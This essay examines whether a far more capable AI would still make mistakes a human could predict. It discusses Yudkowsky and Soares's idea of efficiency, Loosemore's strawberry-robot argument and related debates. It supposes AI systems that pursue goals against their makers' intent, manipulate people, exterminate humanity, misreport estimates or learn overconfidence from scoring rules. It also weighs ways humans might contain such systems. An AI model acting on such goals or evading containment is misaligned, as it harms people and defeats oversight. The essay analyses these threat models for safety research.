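# Would a Much Smarter AI Still Miss Obvious Moves?

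## What counts as missing an obvious move

Writers on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, have long disagreed about whether a very capable AI would still make simple mistakes. They usually have in mind a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far better than any human at nearly all cognitive work. Many people expect even such an agent to have some weakness that an ordinary person could spot. Others think that anything so capable would already have found and fixed it. Much of the disagreement comes from both sides using the words "mistake" and "obvious" loosely.

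Suppose you are a club player watching a chess master castle early and then break up the pawns sheltering the king. The move looks bad. Either the master has blundered or you have missed something, and studying the board longer may not tell you which, because your reading of the board is what's in doubt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, describes a player in this position in his story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Humman, a small-town amateur, puts his chances against a visiting International Master at forty per cent. The visitor's title implies a rating of at least 2400 on the Elo scale, which converts the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score. Humman would need a rating of about 2330 to justify his estimate, and his is far lower. He loses, and afterwards kindly tells the master that the early castling had looked like a mistake at first, but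 that the master defended the resulting weaknesses very well.

Humman might instead have reasoned as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose the master plays 1,000 moves, 10 of them blunders, and you catch 8 of the 10. You also wrongly condemn a tenth of the 990 sound moves, because their point lies deeper than you can see. You will have condemned 107 moves, of which only 8, about one in thirteen, were blunders. Now suppose you speak up only in crude cases, as when the master leaves a queen where a pawn can take it for nothing. You catch fewer blunders, perhaps 4, but you wrongly condemn only one sound move. Four of your five complaints are now right, although the gap in strength between you and the master hasn't changed. That gap matters a great deal, but so does how reliable your judgement is in that particular kind of position.

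### Obvious to whom

An obvious move is an option that a given observer finds quickly and correctly judges to be better for the agent's own goals. Humman's preference for a different move does not qualify if the castling was sound, however sure he felt. Neither does an option that he would find only after a week of analysis, or one that is better only for the observer's purposes.

The definition also makes obviousness depend on who is looking at the move. A club player sees at a glance a simple knight fork that a beginner may need ten minutes to find. A chess program may take a fraction of a second to find a forced mate that no spectator would ever find. Any agent that plays less than perfectly therefore misses moves that would be obvious to some possible observer, so we can't say whether it misses obvious moves until we specify the observer. In arguments about advanced AI, the observer is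 nearly always an unaided human, and the claim at issue is that such a person could correctly identify when a far more capable agent should have chosen differently.

A blind spot is a class of situations in which an agent errs systematically, though it does well in situations that seem harder. For example, a chess player who is very skilled at intricate attacks but regularly mishandles simple king and pawn endings has a blind spot. A single mistake, such as leaving a rook hanging at the end of a long day, doesn't count as one.

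A predictable error is a mistake whose direction or kind an observer can name before it happens. In Yudkowsky's story, the master can name one of Humman's before the next game begins. Humman no longer throws pieces away on the very next move, but he arranges defences that look solid now without imagining the board five or fifteen moves later, so they will keep turning into weaknesses that surprise him. Recognising an error once it is on the board is much easier. Spectators may all know that a tired grandmaster will drop a piece at some point in a long match, and they will see it when it happens, but none of them could have said which piece or when.

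Three questions need separate answers, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next: whether an advanced AI would make errors at all, whether a weaker observer could predict them, and whether anyone could rely on them. An opponent who wants to exploit a predictable error still has to create the situation in which it occurs before the agent notices and corrects the error.

### Failures that are not mistakes

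An agent makes a simple error when it has the information, means and motive to take a better option but does not take it. Several other things look the same to an observer.

Some tasks are impossible for any agent. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider where an agent would still fail if it had as much computing power and memory as the laws of physics allow. Their main example is a chaotic system, in which a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially, roughly as *δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)*, where *δ₀* is the initial uncertainty and *λ* is a rate that depends on the system. A forecast is useful until the uncertainty reaches some tolerable limit *Δ*, which happens at time *T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)*. Better measurement shrinks *δ₀*, but *T* grows only logarithmically as it does. If errors double every day, instruments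 a thousand times more precise add about ten days to the forecast, and instruments a million times more precise add about twenty. Quantum mechanics also limits how precise the instruments can become, because some uncertainty is unavoidable at the scale of atoms.

Weather is a familiar example of a chaotic system. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere do worse after about ten days than a guess based on the location's historical climate. Later methods may extend that limit, but the argument requires only that a limit exists. A superintelligence might still predict a chaotic system's statistics better than people do, since these are often predictable even when the system's exact behavior is not. Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of some chaotic systems also change unpredictably, which limits this advantage.

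An agent that cannot forecast next month's rain has not missed an obvious move, because no observer could forecast it better. It would make an error if it confidently predicted rain and planned a harvest around it. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain likely makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable for anyone, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate a person precisely over a long period. This difficulty would come from physics rather than a flaw in the AI. It offers only limited reassurance, since a manipulator may only need to make a person more likely to act in a certain way.

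Lack of information is a more ordinary reason for missing an obvious move. The master in the story tells Humman that Humman surely knows many things the master does not, though not about chess. On a Monday, a visitor may well walk to the one restaurant in town that closes that day, past a dozen residents who could have warned him. His choice was reasonable given what he knew, and it was an error only if he had reason to check and an easy way to do so. Similarly, people often know facts that an AI system has not been given, and from outside its ignorance can look just like stupidity. One test is to supply the missing fact and see whether the behaviour changes.

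A player may also pass up an obvious move because he has another goal. During the game with Humman, the master notices many flaws in his opponent's position but leaves them alone, answering threats and otherwise letting the game run on. A spectator who pointed out a quick win would be right, but the master already knows about it. He wants to give the amateur time to learn something.

An appeal to hidden goals can excuse any mistake. If every bad move might have been a lesson, no evidence could show that the master blundered. That explanation is credible in the story because the master lets small children take a piece or two but never lets them win, and he talks readily about how players improve. Anyone who explains an AI's odd behaviour by its goals needs similar support, such as evidence that the supposed goal also predicts what the system does elsewhere.

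### Whether an AI that ruins its makers' plans must be stupid

Confusing errors with differences in goals has led to a long dispute. Many warnings about AI describe a system that is told to do something good and does something terrible in response. For example, a system told to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of pleasure-inducing chemicals. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore (2014) called such scenarios logically incoherent, arguing that an agent clever enough to overpower humanity would also be clever enough to see that this was not what anyone had meant by happiness.

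Loosemore later illustrated the point on LessWrong, an online forum, with a gardening robot whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planner concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The robot knows all about strawberries, foresees that it will deliver smears of charcoal to the kitchen, and hears the people there protesting. It also understands its own design well enough to know that bad programming produced the plan. To go ahead anyway, it would have to act as though its planner could never be wrong. Loosemore called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility and thought it ludicrous to attribute it to a superintelligence. He complained that his opponents kept discussing "dumb" superintelligences. He expected a system built this way to detect the incoherence in its design and modify itself to be more stable and probably safer.

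One objection was that nobody held the doctrine. A commenter said that Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, whose scenarios were among those Loosemore criticized, did not believe it. Loosemore answered that Steve Omohundro, a researcher who had written about the drives of advanced AI, had accepted at the symposium that the doctrine was implicit in the systems they were all describing.

The more important reply is that the AI knows what its makers meant and does not care. Similarly, people know that evolution shaped their desires in ways that spread genes, and they use contraception anyway without feeling that they have made a mistake. On this account, discovering that a goal differs from what the designers intended affects what an agent does only if the agent already wants to do what they intended. A program may be able to detect the mismatch, but something else in its design has to make it follow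 the intention instead of the goal.

One participant in the discussion pointed out that much therefore depends on how the system is built. Loosemore's critics pictured a goal stored apart from the rest of the system's knowledge, so that learning more about happiness would not change the goal. In the system Loosemore pictured, thousands of weak constraints, drawn from everything it knows, together determine what an instruction means and which plan to follow. Most of these constraints would have to fail at once for the system to choose a plan as perverse as the flamethrower. His critics doubted that this was enough, since people weigh such considerations differently and some have reached appalling conclusions by doing so.

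Whether the robot has missed an obvious move depends on its goal. If the goal is to supply the kitchen with edible strawberries, using the flamethrower is a crude blunder, and Loosemore is right to find it strange in a superintelligence. If the goal is some measurable quantity that burnt strawberries happen to satisfy, the robot has missed nothing. The people in the kitchen are worse off, and they are right about what they wanted, but they have not found a move that better serves the robot's goal. Loosemore's argument is therefore good evidence against stories of catastrophe in which an AI fails at its own goal because it overlooks something obvious. It is not evidence against stories in which the AI succeeds at something its makers did not want, unless he can also show that capable systems will take their goals from what their makers meant.

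### Blind spots or film plots

The wider argument goes back to LessWrong's early years. In one thread from that time, a commenter claimed to beat a chess computer regularly, despite being an awful player, because it could not press the button on a physical clock and ran out of time. The commenter advised competing where the stronger party is weak, much as people use quarantine to hold off fast-evolving microbes, and wrote that a dangerous AI "may well have huge blind spots" because the space of possible minds is so large.

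Another commenter replied that this works in films, where the heroes need a weakness to exploit, but rarely in real life. Chimpanzees can beat people in unarmed combat, but that would not help them against a civilisation with nuclear weapons. Someone also joked that the clock trick would beat a paralysed human opponent. The criticism is fair, because a player with no hands is unable to act and has overlooked nothing.

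The appeal to the size of mind space is also weaker than it sounds. Yudkowsky pointed out in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* that if a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, there are two to the trillionth power possible designs, so a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. The designs no doubt include a brilliant strategist that cannot open a door, but this doesn't show how likely engineers are to build it.

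Another participant expected a superintelligence to search for its own blind spots. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have reason to do this, because people might use a weakness to destroy it, leaving fewer paperclips. The participant who had argued that such an AI could still have blind spots partly agreed, but answered that the remaining flaws would be the ones that kept the AI from finding them, and that nobody knew enough about self-modifying systems to say how many there would be or how large.

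That thread contained all the main positions in the debate. One holds that a large enough advantage in intelligence removes every mistake a weaker observer could predict, making the agent efficient relative to that observer. Another holds that simple errors persist at every level of ability, though their form may change. A third holds that the flaws people imagine in an AI reflect those people and the stories they know more than they reflect the machine.

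Plans for living with advanced AI depend on which of these views is nearest the truth. Anyone who hopes to contain or defeat a hostile system by exploiting a weakness needs that weakness to exist, to be foreseeable, and to stay unrepaired until it is needed. Loosemore's optimism depends on nearly the opposite, a system too sensible to carry out an absurd instruction. The commenter who believed in blind spots did not find them reassuring: "Insane is not the same as stupid, and it's not the same as safe." An operator who hands an AI control of a power grid because it is brilliant at other things has reason to fear blind spots even if the AI isn't hostile.

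## The case that a much smarter agent makes no mistake a weaker one can predict

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have given the fullest defence of the view that enough intelligence removes predictable mistakes. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against building superintelligence at all. On its website, they answer the question *Won’t we be able to exploit the AI’s critical weakness?* with "No", and call the expectation of a fatal flaw, such as a lack of creativity, "Hollywood logic". They accept that a superintelligence would make errors, but they think people could not predict which ones.

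### Efficient relative to whom

Yudkowsky calls an agent of this kind "efficient". The definition comes from *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on Arbital, a reference website he contributed to. An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to you and within some domain, if you can't predict which way its estimates will be biased. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of.

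Both properties depend on the observer. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. If Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to you, you look for what you missed. He is efficient relative to you but not relative to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. He may lose to Stockfish by playing moves it easily refutes, but you couldn't have found better ones without a computer. Both properties also depend on the domain, since Carlsen's skill at chess gives him no advantage over you in knowing which restaurants in your town close on Mondays.

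Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a player who is only moderately better than you will usually win but will still make blunders that you correctly recognise. For the player to be efficient relative to you, the gap has to be so wide that when a move looks bad to you, you doubt your own analysis rather than the move. In the invented figures for a club player watching a master, four out of five of the club player's crudest complaints were right, so the master was not efficient relative to the club player, even though he would have won nearly every game between them.

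According to Arbital, no instrumentally efficient agents are known outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe, which programs play perfectly. Even chess programs far stronger than any human were efficient only relative to an ordinary person, not to humanity as a whole, because a strong player with hours to think might still have found a better move. Nobody has yet observed an efficient superintelligence, so the prediction that one will exist has to rest on argument and analogy.

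### Hydrogen atoms and share prices

Suppose that aliens whose science is thousands of years ahead of ours visit the Earth and estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Their answer will be wrong, since nobody could calculate such a number exactly, but we have no idea whether it will be too high or too low. It would be odd to predict that they will guess about 10 per cent too low because they will probably overlook how light hydrogen atoms are. If we can think of that, so can they, and they will already have adjusted their figure.

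The price of a heavily traded share is the closest everyday equivalent to such an estimator. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an uncle who loves Super Mario and so buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 each. The people selling to him have also heard of Super Mario. If nobody in finance had, and the shares cost a dollar, the first fund to learn of the game would have rushed to buy them and pushed the price up. When traders buy or sell to profit from a fact, the price comes to reflect it, and they now compete to do this milliseconds before their rivals. Any errors that remain are mostly ones that hardly anyone can spot in time to profit from them.

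Prices can still be badly wrong, and a few people do beat the market. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the investor Warren Buffett, who bought into Bank of America when it was struggling in 2011 and gained twelve billion dollars over six years. He was right about one company among thousands. They also have friends who made money by foreseeing how the COVID lockdowns would affect shares. So the uncle could be right, though there is still a strong presumption that he is wrong.

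The comparison is less helpful in explaining why an AI would be efficient. Share prices become more accurate because outsiders make money by correcting them. An AI's estimates have no similar crowd correcting them, so the AI would have to find and fix its own errors.

Markets also produce only estimates, not plans. Arbital concedes that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars to set up a market that would design a nuclear plant so well that no engineer could propose a better one. Companies do choose plans, but even large firms with many clever employees often miss moves that outsiders find obvious. For example, a company's shares may jump when it fires its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that he was a mistake. He stayed that long because they had no way to profit from correcting the mistake.

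### Why the errors average out to zero

The claim about estimates has a short mathematical core. Call the observer A, the agent B, and the unknown quantity *V*. A's estimate is *E[V | I_A]*, the average value of *V* over all the possibilities that A's information leaves open. B's estimate is *E[V | I_B]*. Suppose that B has all of A's information and perhaps more, and that both reason correctly from the same prior, meaning the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence. The law of iterated expectations then gives

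*E[ E[V | I_B] | I_A ] = E[V | I_A]*.

A's best guess at B's estimate is A's own estimate. B's error is *E[V | I_B] − V*, so A expects that error to be *E[V | I_A] − E[V | I_A]*, which is zero.

An example with a school shows why the law holds. You know only that a pupil attends the school, so you estimate her height as the school average. B also knows which class she is in and uses the class average. B's estimate may be higher or lower than yours, but the class averages, weighted by class size, average out to the school average, so you have no reason to expect B's estimate to be too high or too low.

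Suppose a scale reads 10 per cent low, so a 100-kilogram crate shows as 90. If B knows about the fault, B divides the reading by 0.9 and answers 100. If the scale also wobbles by a kilogram either way, B's answer will be slightly off, but you can't predict in which direction. If you know about the fault and B doesn't, B answers 90, and you can predict both the direction and the size of the error. The prediction holds however much better B is at physics, until B tests the scale with a known weight or learns about the fault in some other way.

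B's expected error can be zero even when its estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. A lottery ticket that pays £100 one time in ten is worth £10 on average. If B estimates the payout at £10, you can be 90 per cent sure that this will turn out too high, yet B has made no mistake, because nine chances of being £10 too high balance one chance of being £90 too low. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about share prices, which rise on most days. The frequent small rises may balance rarer and larger falls. The argument therefore rules out errors with a predictable nonzero average, but not errors whose direction an observer can guess most of the time.

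In *Disagreement is unpredictable*, the economist Robin Hanson (2002) proved that when two ideal reasoners share a prior but have different private information, neither can tell the other whether the other's later estimate will be above or below the speaker's current one. For example, suppose the crate weighs either 90 or 100 kilograms, with equal chances, and one scale in ten has the fault. The scale shows 90. B knows only how common the fault is, so B estimates 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 100, or 91. You have inspected the scale and found it faulty, so you privately expect B to be 9 kilograms too low. But if B knows that you inspected it and you say "too low", B works out that the scale must be faulty and moves to 100, which makes your prediction wrong. Anyone who hopes to profit from an agent's predictable error therefore has to keep the agent from learning of the prediction.

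Real people foresee each other's disagreements all the time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who relied on an observation of Hanson's in *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, called the behaviour of these ideal reasoners "completely unlike real life". People start from different assumptions and reason badly, and any physical AI will also have to take shortcuts. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, studied agents who would like to reason perfectly but lack the computing power. If such agents agree that their estimates pass certain easy consistency checks, they can knowingly keep disagreeing about a question only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. So anyone who knowingly keeps disagreeing with a superintelligence under those conditions is claiming that one side's reasoning is skewed, and needs some evidence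 that it is the AI's.

The epistemic half has three main premises: the agent has all the observer's relevant information, the two share a prior, and both reason correctly. The observer must also see the agent's honest estimate, since an agent may have reasons to misreport it. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect the third premise to become more accurate as systems improve. They argue that minds that start with the same information tend to converge on the same predictions as they get better at predicting, because there is only one reality to predict.

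Whether training pushes a system that way depends on how its developers score it. Suppose they reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever happened. For an event with an 80 per cent chance, reporting 80 per cent honestly scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.8. The system will learn to claim certainty, and anyone who knows the scoring rule can predict that it will be overconfident. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability solves the problem, because honest probabilities then score best on average. Under the old rule, more computing power would only have made the system learn to be overconfident sooner.

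### If plan Y beats plan X

People often claim that a hypothetical AI would follow a particular plan. Arbital's standard example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent that wants only to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone says that it would follow plan X, and you think of plan Y, which you expect to yield more paperclips. If the agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you, it will use X only if Y has a flaw you missed or X will work better than you thought. You can't conclude that the agent will use Y, because it may have found a third plan that is better than both.

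The mathematics behind this is simpler than for estimates. Let *S_A* be the set of plans that you can think of and *S_B* the set that the agent can think of, and let *U* be the value of a plan by the agent's own goals. If *S_B* contains everything in *S_A*, then

*max U over S_B ≥ max U over S_A*.

Suppose your three plans would yield 4, 6 and 7 million paperclips. If an agent knows all three and has found another that would yield 9 million, it gets 9 million. If its extra plans are all worse than yours, it still gets 7 million, because adding options never lowers the value of the best one.

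This argument holds only if the agent judges its options correctly. An agent that mistakes a plan worth 3 million for one worth 10 million may choose it over a better plan, and would then have done better with a shorter list that left it out. The effect of noisy judgement as the list grows needs separate mathematical treatment. The agent must also be able to think of every useful plan that you can, carry it out, and have the facts that make it attractive. You have to know the agent's goals, or comparing two plans won't tell you which it will prefer. Even if all these conditions hold, the agent's plan may turn out worse than yours through bad luck, because the agent maximizes the expected outcome rather than the actual one.

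Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which an AI ordered to bring about world peace decides to exterminate humanity. It uses rockets to lift a city into the sky, planning to drop it like a meteor, and posts robots there for the heroes to fight. Many people in the audience can think of something more effective. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, whether Ultron had better ways to achieve its stated ends, and it promptly produced a long list that included a virus. The test is good evidence that this oversight is unrealistic, but weaker evidence that an AI would examine its own plans as critically, because the model had been asked to look for a better plan.

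People also go wrong by imagining a paperclip maximizer as a person they could persuade that humans are productive and that trading with them would yield more paperclips. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* avoids this by describing a machine with no mind. For every action it could output, the machine looks ahead to see how many paperclips the future would contain, then outputs the action with the highest count. There is nobody to persuade, so you have to ask whether the future would contain more paperclips if the machine traded with humans or if it used their atoms.

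The time machine metaphor concerns bias, not how capable an AI would be. A time machine could produce the key to any code at once by looking ahead to see which key works, and no real agent could do that. A fairly strong amateur might beat a chess program from 1985 and notice that it moved its queen more often than winning required. By 2015 an unaided person could no longer find such habits in the best programs, and could explain a move only by saying that it probably led to a win. The programs may still have had habits, but people needed another program to detect them.

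### A proof from two assumptions

A commenter on Arbital's page on efficiency offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. The proof assumes first that an AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about, and second that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions. If humans could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too. It would then know that it was biased, which contradicts the first assumption, so humans cannot predict any of its remaining errors.

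The assumption that an agent will correct the biases it knows about is fairly safe for numerical estimates. An agent that expects its figures to be 10 per cent low can raise them, and if it expects the new figures to be wrong too, it can adjust them again. The assumption is less safe for actions. People who know that they always underestimate how long a job will take often go on doing it, and a doctor doesn't become faster in emergencies just by knowing that she is slow. An agent may also knowingly keep a bias because it would lose more by removing it.

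The proof depends mostly on the other assumption, which is ambiguous. Being better at predicting errors could mean predicting more of them or predicting every one that a human can. Suppose an editor catches 95 of the 100 errors in her own manuscript and you catch 20. She is far better at this than you are, but three of your 20 may be among the five she missed. The proof requires her to have caught all 20. If we define a superintelligence as an agent that catches every error a human can, the proof is valid, but the definition already contains the conclusion, and we still have to ask whether anyone will build such an agent.

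An agent may also have trouble finding errors in its own thinking. An editor who is wrong about how a word is spelled will approve the misspelling each time she rereads the page, because she checks it against the same belief that produced it. A much less skilled reader may see the mistake immediately. This doesn't show that a superintelligence would have such errors, but greater skill at checking removes them only if the checks are independent of their cause.

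### Whether the agent would hunt down its own weaknesses

Another argument is that the agent has a motive to look for independent checks. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves unless their designers counteract the tendency. The reason, according to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, is that whatever you want, you can probably get more of it by making yourself smarter.

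Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* illustrates the pressure with a variant of Omohundro's example. An agent prefers being in San Francisco to being in Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and each time it will pay $50 for a taxi to the city it prefers. After three rides it is back where it started and has lost $150. Anyone who knows its preferences can predict the loss, but the agent can notice it too, even without a theory of rationality, if it dislikes wasting money. Its programmers would want to remove the flaw for the same reason.

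Real people show a subtler inconsistency, which economists call the Allais paradox. Most prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, yet most also prefer a 9 per cent chance of $5 million to a 10 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles can be decided by rolling two ten-sided dice in turn, so that either gamble can pay only if the first die shows a nine. Somebody with both preferences will pay a cent to swap the 10 per cent gamble for the 9 per cent one. If the first die then shows a nine, the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and they will pay another cent to swap back.

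If an error is simple enough for a person to predict, a much more powerful agent has enough computing power to predict it too. And if the error is large enough for people to care about, it probably harms the agent's results enough to be worth removing. Arbital accepts that the agent would still be somewhat inconsistent, because perfect consistency would take too much computing. Suppose you ask it how likely some mathematical statement is to be true, and it answers 30 per cent. You then ask how likely it is that the statement and a certain helpful lemma are both true. Thinking about the lemma suggests a way to prove the statement, so the agent answers 40 per cent, although two claims can't be more likely together than one of them is alone. A person watching could point out the discrepancy afterwards. The argument rules out only large discrepancies that someone could name in advance.

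The same page describes several ways the argument could fail. Some errors might not harm the agent, so it never removes them. People could then predict these errors but could not use them to make the agent worse off. An agent might also become powerful without the kind of optimization that removes predictable errors. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* gives the example of developers who apply large amounts of computing power to known algorithms and somehow prevent the resulting system from modifying itself or building other agents. If the process that made an agent powerful did not correct a particular kind of flaw, the flaw could survive, provided the agent's own attempts at improvement did not correct it either.

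The agent in the taxi loses money on every trip, so it has constant evidence that something is wrong. A flaw that appears only in a situation that neither training nor the agent's own tests have produced causes no losses until that situation arises. The agent has every reason to look for such a flaw, but no losses to guide its search. A person who happens to think of the situation might find the flaw first, though that is less likely if the agent can invent far more test situations than people can.

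To repair itself, an AI must also be able to change how it works. In 2025, AIs understood their own weights (the learned numbers that determine what they do) no better than people understand their own neurons, and they could not rebuild themselves at will. Yudkowsky and Soares, writing that year, expect this to change. They add that an AI would fix only what it regarded as a flaw, such as a habit of misjudging evidence, so the argument does not support Loosemore's hope that a superintelligence would modify itself to be safer.

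### Whether danger depends on efficiency

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a different kind of objection in the comments on Arbital's efficiency page. The page's author had argued that corporations are not superintelligences, because people can so often name mistakes that corporations are making. Christiano replied that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency. He took the term to mean, roughly, being smarter than humans in every way, whereas people who worry about AI usually have in mind systems that are smarter in some ways. In his view, going from "some ways" to "every way" does not change the nature of the safety problem or of AI's economic value, only how hard it is for humans to do anything useful.

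He even thought that assuming an agent smarter in every way made the safety problem easier, and he was willing to assume efficiency relative to an average college graduate as a first step. One reason, suggested in a comment on Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, is that many of the problems Yudkowsky described as hard concern agents that are not yet efficient, especially in predicting human behaviour. An AI that can run a factory but misjudges how people will react to its plans may do harm that a more capable one would have foreseen.

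Yudkowsky answered that efficiency is extremely plausible given enough raw cognitive power, and that markets and game-playing programs are understandable precedents. Assuming efficiency is also a short way to answer anyone who says that a very capable AI will pursue its goal one way when a person can see a better way. He agreed that the assumption is often stronger than the conclusion requires. But he insisted that an AI that is efficient in no domain is not relevant, since it could not even play superhuman chess.

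Christiano is right that a system can be dangerous while still missing obvious moves. Arbital partly agrees, calling efficiency sufficient but not necessary for abilities such as anticipating any tactic a human has thought of. Yudkowsky's reply works against people who grant that an AI is vastly more capable than they are but still count on it to overlook a plan they found in five minutes. His remark about chess goes too far, unless he meant efficiency relative to ordinary players. A program can be strong enough over a whole game to beat every human and still occasionally play a move that a grandmaster could correct, as Arbital's page allows. Go programs that outplay professionals have since made blunders that amateurs can recognise.

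## The case that simple errors persist at every level of ability

People who expect even a superintelligence to make simple errors can grant that it would beat us at most things, including designing engines, writing software and playing chess. Their arguments contradict the claim of efficiency only if a weaker observer could name the error before it happened. Some of the arguments, if they succeeded, would show that an observer could do so, but others show only that errors would continue, which Yudkowsky and Soares already accept.

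### Ability is not a single quantity

Kevin Kelly argues on his blog, The Technium, that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He rejects the picture of intelligence as a ladder, on which anything far above us must be above us in every respect. Goldfeder (2026) argues that even human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, and only looks general to us because we judge it by the tasks that people can do.

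Someone who can do calculus can nearly always add, so we have learned to infer easy skills from hard ones. That inference depends on how human brains work and how schools teach, and it may not hold for an AI with a different origin. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI will combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman performance in others, and that even within one domain it will sometimes mix superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make.

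The philosopher Nick Bostrom urged readers to picture a vast space of possible minds, with human minds as a tiny cluster inside it. Eric Drexler, an engineer who studies the prospects for AI, replied in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that minds are themselves a tiny cluster in a larger space of intelligent systems. For example, a coordinated pool of AI programs might do theoretical physics, design spacecraft and develop better AI without containing anything like a mind.

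As with the earlier appeal to mind space, the number of possible designs is poor evidence of which ones engineers will build. But arithmetic shows why uneven ability matters. Suppose a task draws on 50 separate abilities, and a new system has a 95 per cent chance of surpassing the best human at each. If the chances are independent, the probability that it surpasses humans at all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, which leaves a 92 per cent chance of at least one weakness. If the chance for each ability rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance of a weakness falls to about 5 per cent. A weakness is therefore likely in an uneven system that is somewhat ahead of people, and much less likely in one that is far ahead.

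The chances may not be independent either. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) was better than GPT-3 at almost everything except the tasks GPT-3 had already mastered and those GPT-4 still could not do. A person, by contrast, usually improves in only a few areas in a year. If the same advances in training improve most of a system's abilities together, it will have fewer weak spots than the calculation suggests.

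Those who expect specialisation to continue point to triathlon champions, who don't usually win the separate races for swimmers, cyclists and runners. Similarly, a general AI might always lose to specialised ones. It would then be inefficient relative to them, but a champion triathlete still outruns nearly all the spectators. Kelly's conclusion also goes too far. Adults and toddlers differ along many dimensions, but we can sensibly call the adult more capable because the adult is ahead on almost all of them.

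### Flaws that training leaves alone

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal would assume that an advanced AI has both mental flaws and bugs until someone gives a good reason to think otherwise, because every human has mental flaws and all complex software has bugs. Developers will remove the flaws that harm the AI's performance on the tasks they care about, but they have much less reason to find the others.

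Titotal gives the example of Bobby Fischer, a world chess champion who believed wild conspiracy theories. His beliefs did not weaken his chess, so no number of tournaments would have corrected them. Titotal thinks "idiot savant" AIs are likely for the same reason. In the discussion of the post *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, titotal said that nobody will debug the geopolitical abilities of an AI designed to build paperclips. AGI here means an AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks.

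Arbital defines efficiency relative to a domain as well as an observer, so the definition leaves room for such gaps. The disagreement is largely about how many domains an AI's training would leave untested. Fischer could win at chess while ignoring politics, but an AI that runs a multinational company has to plan for years ahead, negotiate, protect its computers and anticipate governments. Companies will want AIs that do these things well, so they will train and test them on these skills. Titotal agrees that an AI trained across a huge number of domains would have a far better chance of taking over the world than one trained only to solve mathematical problems, but expects any method of training to leave some gaps.

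An agent may also hold a mistaken belief that evidence cannot correct. Titotal imagines an AI that reasons by the rules of probability but starts out almost certain that the Earth is flat. Suppose it gives odds of a billion to one against a round Earth, and each new photograph from orbit is ten times as likely if the Earth is round as if it is flat. Nine independent photographs would bring it to even odds, and three more would bring the odds to a thousand to one in favour. Extreme confidence alone would only delay the correction. But if the AI also believes that conspirators would forge such photographs, it will expect to see them whether the Earth is round or flat, and no number of them will change its mind. Titotal expects such an AI to adopt ever more elaborate conspiracy theories.

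You could predict this AI's mistakes however quickly it reasoned. The proof that an observer can't predict the direction of a better-informed agent's errors assumed that both start from the same prior, and here they don't. The example therefore describes a real exception to epistemic efficiency. How training would produce such an AI is less clear. An AI that planned shipping routes on a flat map would lose money on every voyage, and its developers would notice. To survive training, the belief would have to resist evidence and cause no losses in any situation that the developers test.

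### Whether a general learner would fill the gaps

Drexler's work shows why a sufficiently intelligent system would not automatically learn whatever it lacked, contrary to the usual reply. He observes that we call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because she performs well. In people, the two abilities usually go together, so we seldom separate them. But if a drug stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, she might still solve hard problems brilliantly, and we would still call her intelligent.

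AI developers routinely separate learning from performance. They can train a system, freeze its software and release it, after which it performs without learning anything lasting. They can also pool the experience of many copies, train a new version on it and release that version as an upgrade. Drexler drew the distinction between learning and performance to argue that highly capable AI need not be unstable or hard to control. The distinction also shows why a system that can learn a great deal may not yet be competent at everything.

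Suppose an AI could learn Finnish in an hour but hasn't yet done so. If you ask it to translate a letter, a six-year-old in Helsinki may be able to correct it. Until the AI learns the language, it is not efficient at Finnish relative to the child, but anyone who wants to exploit the weakness has only about an hour once it starts learning. If the developers have frozen the system so that it can't retain new lessons, the weakness may last until the next upgrade, and every copy will share it. The upgrade can then give every copy a lesson learned from one copy's mistake.

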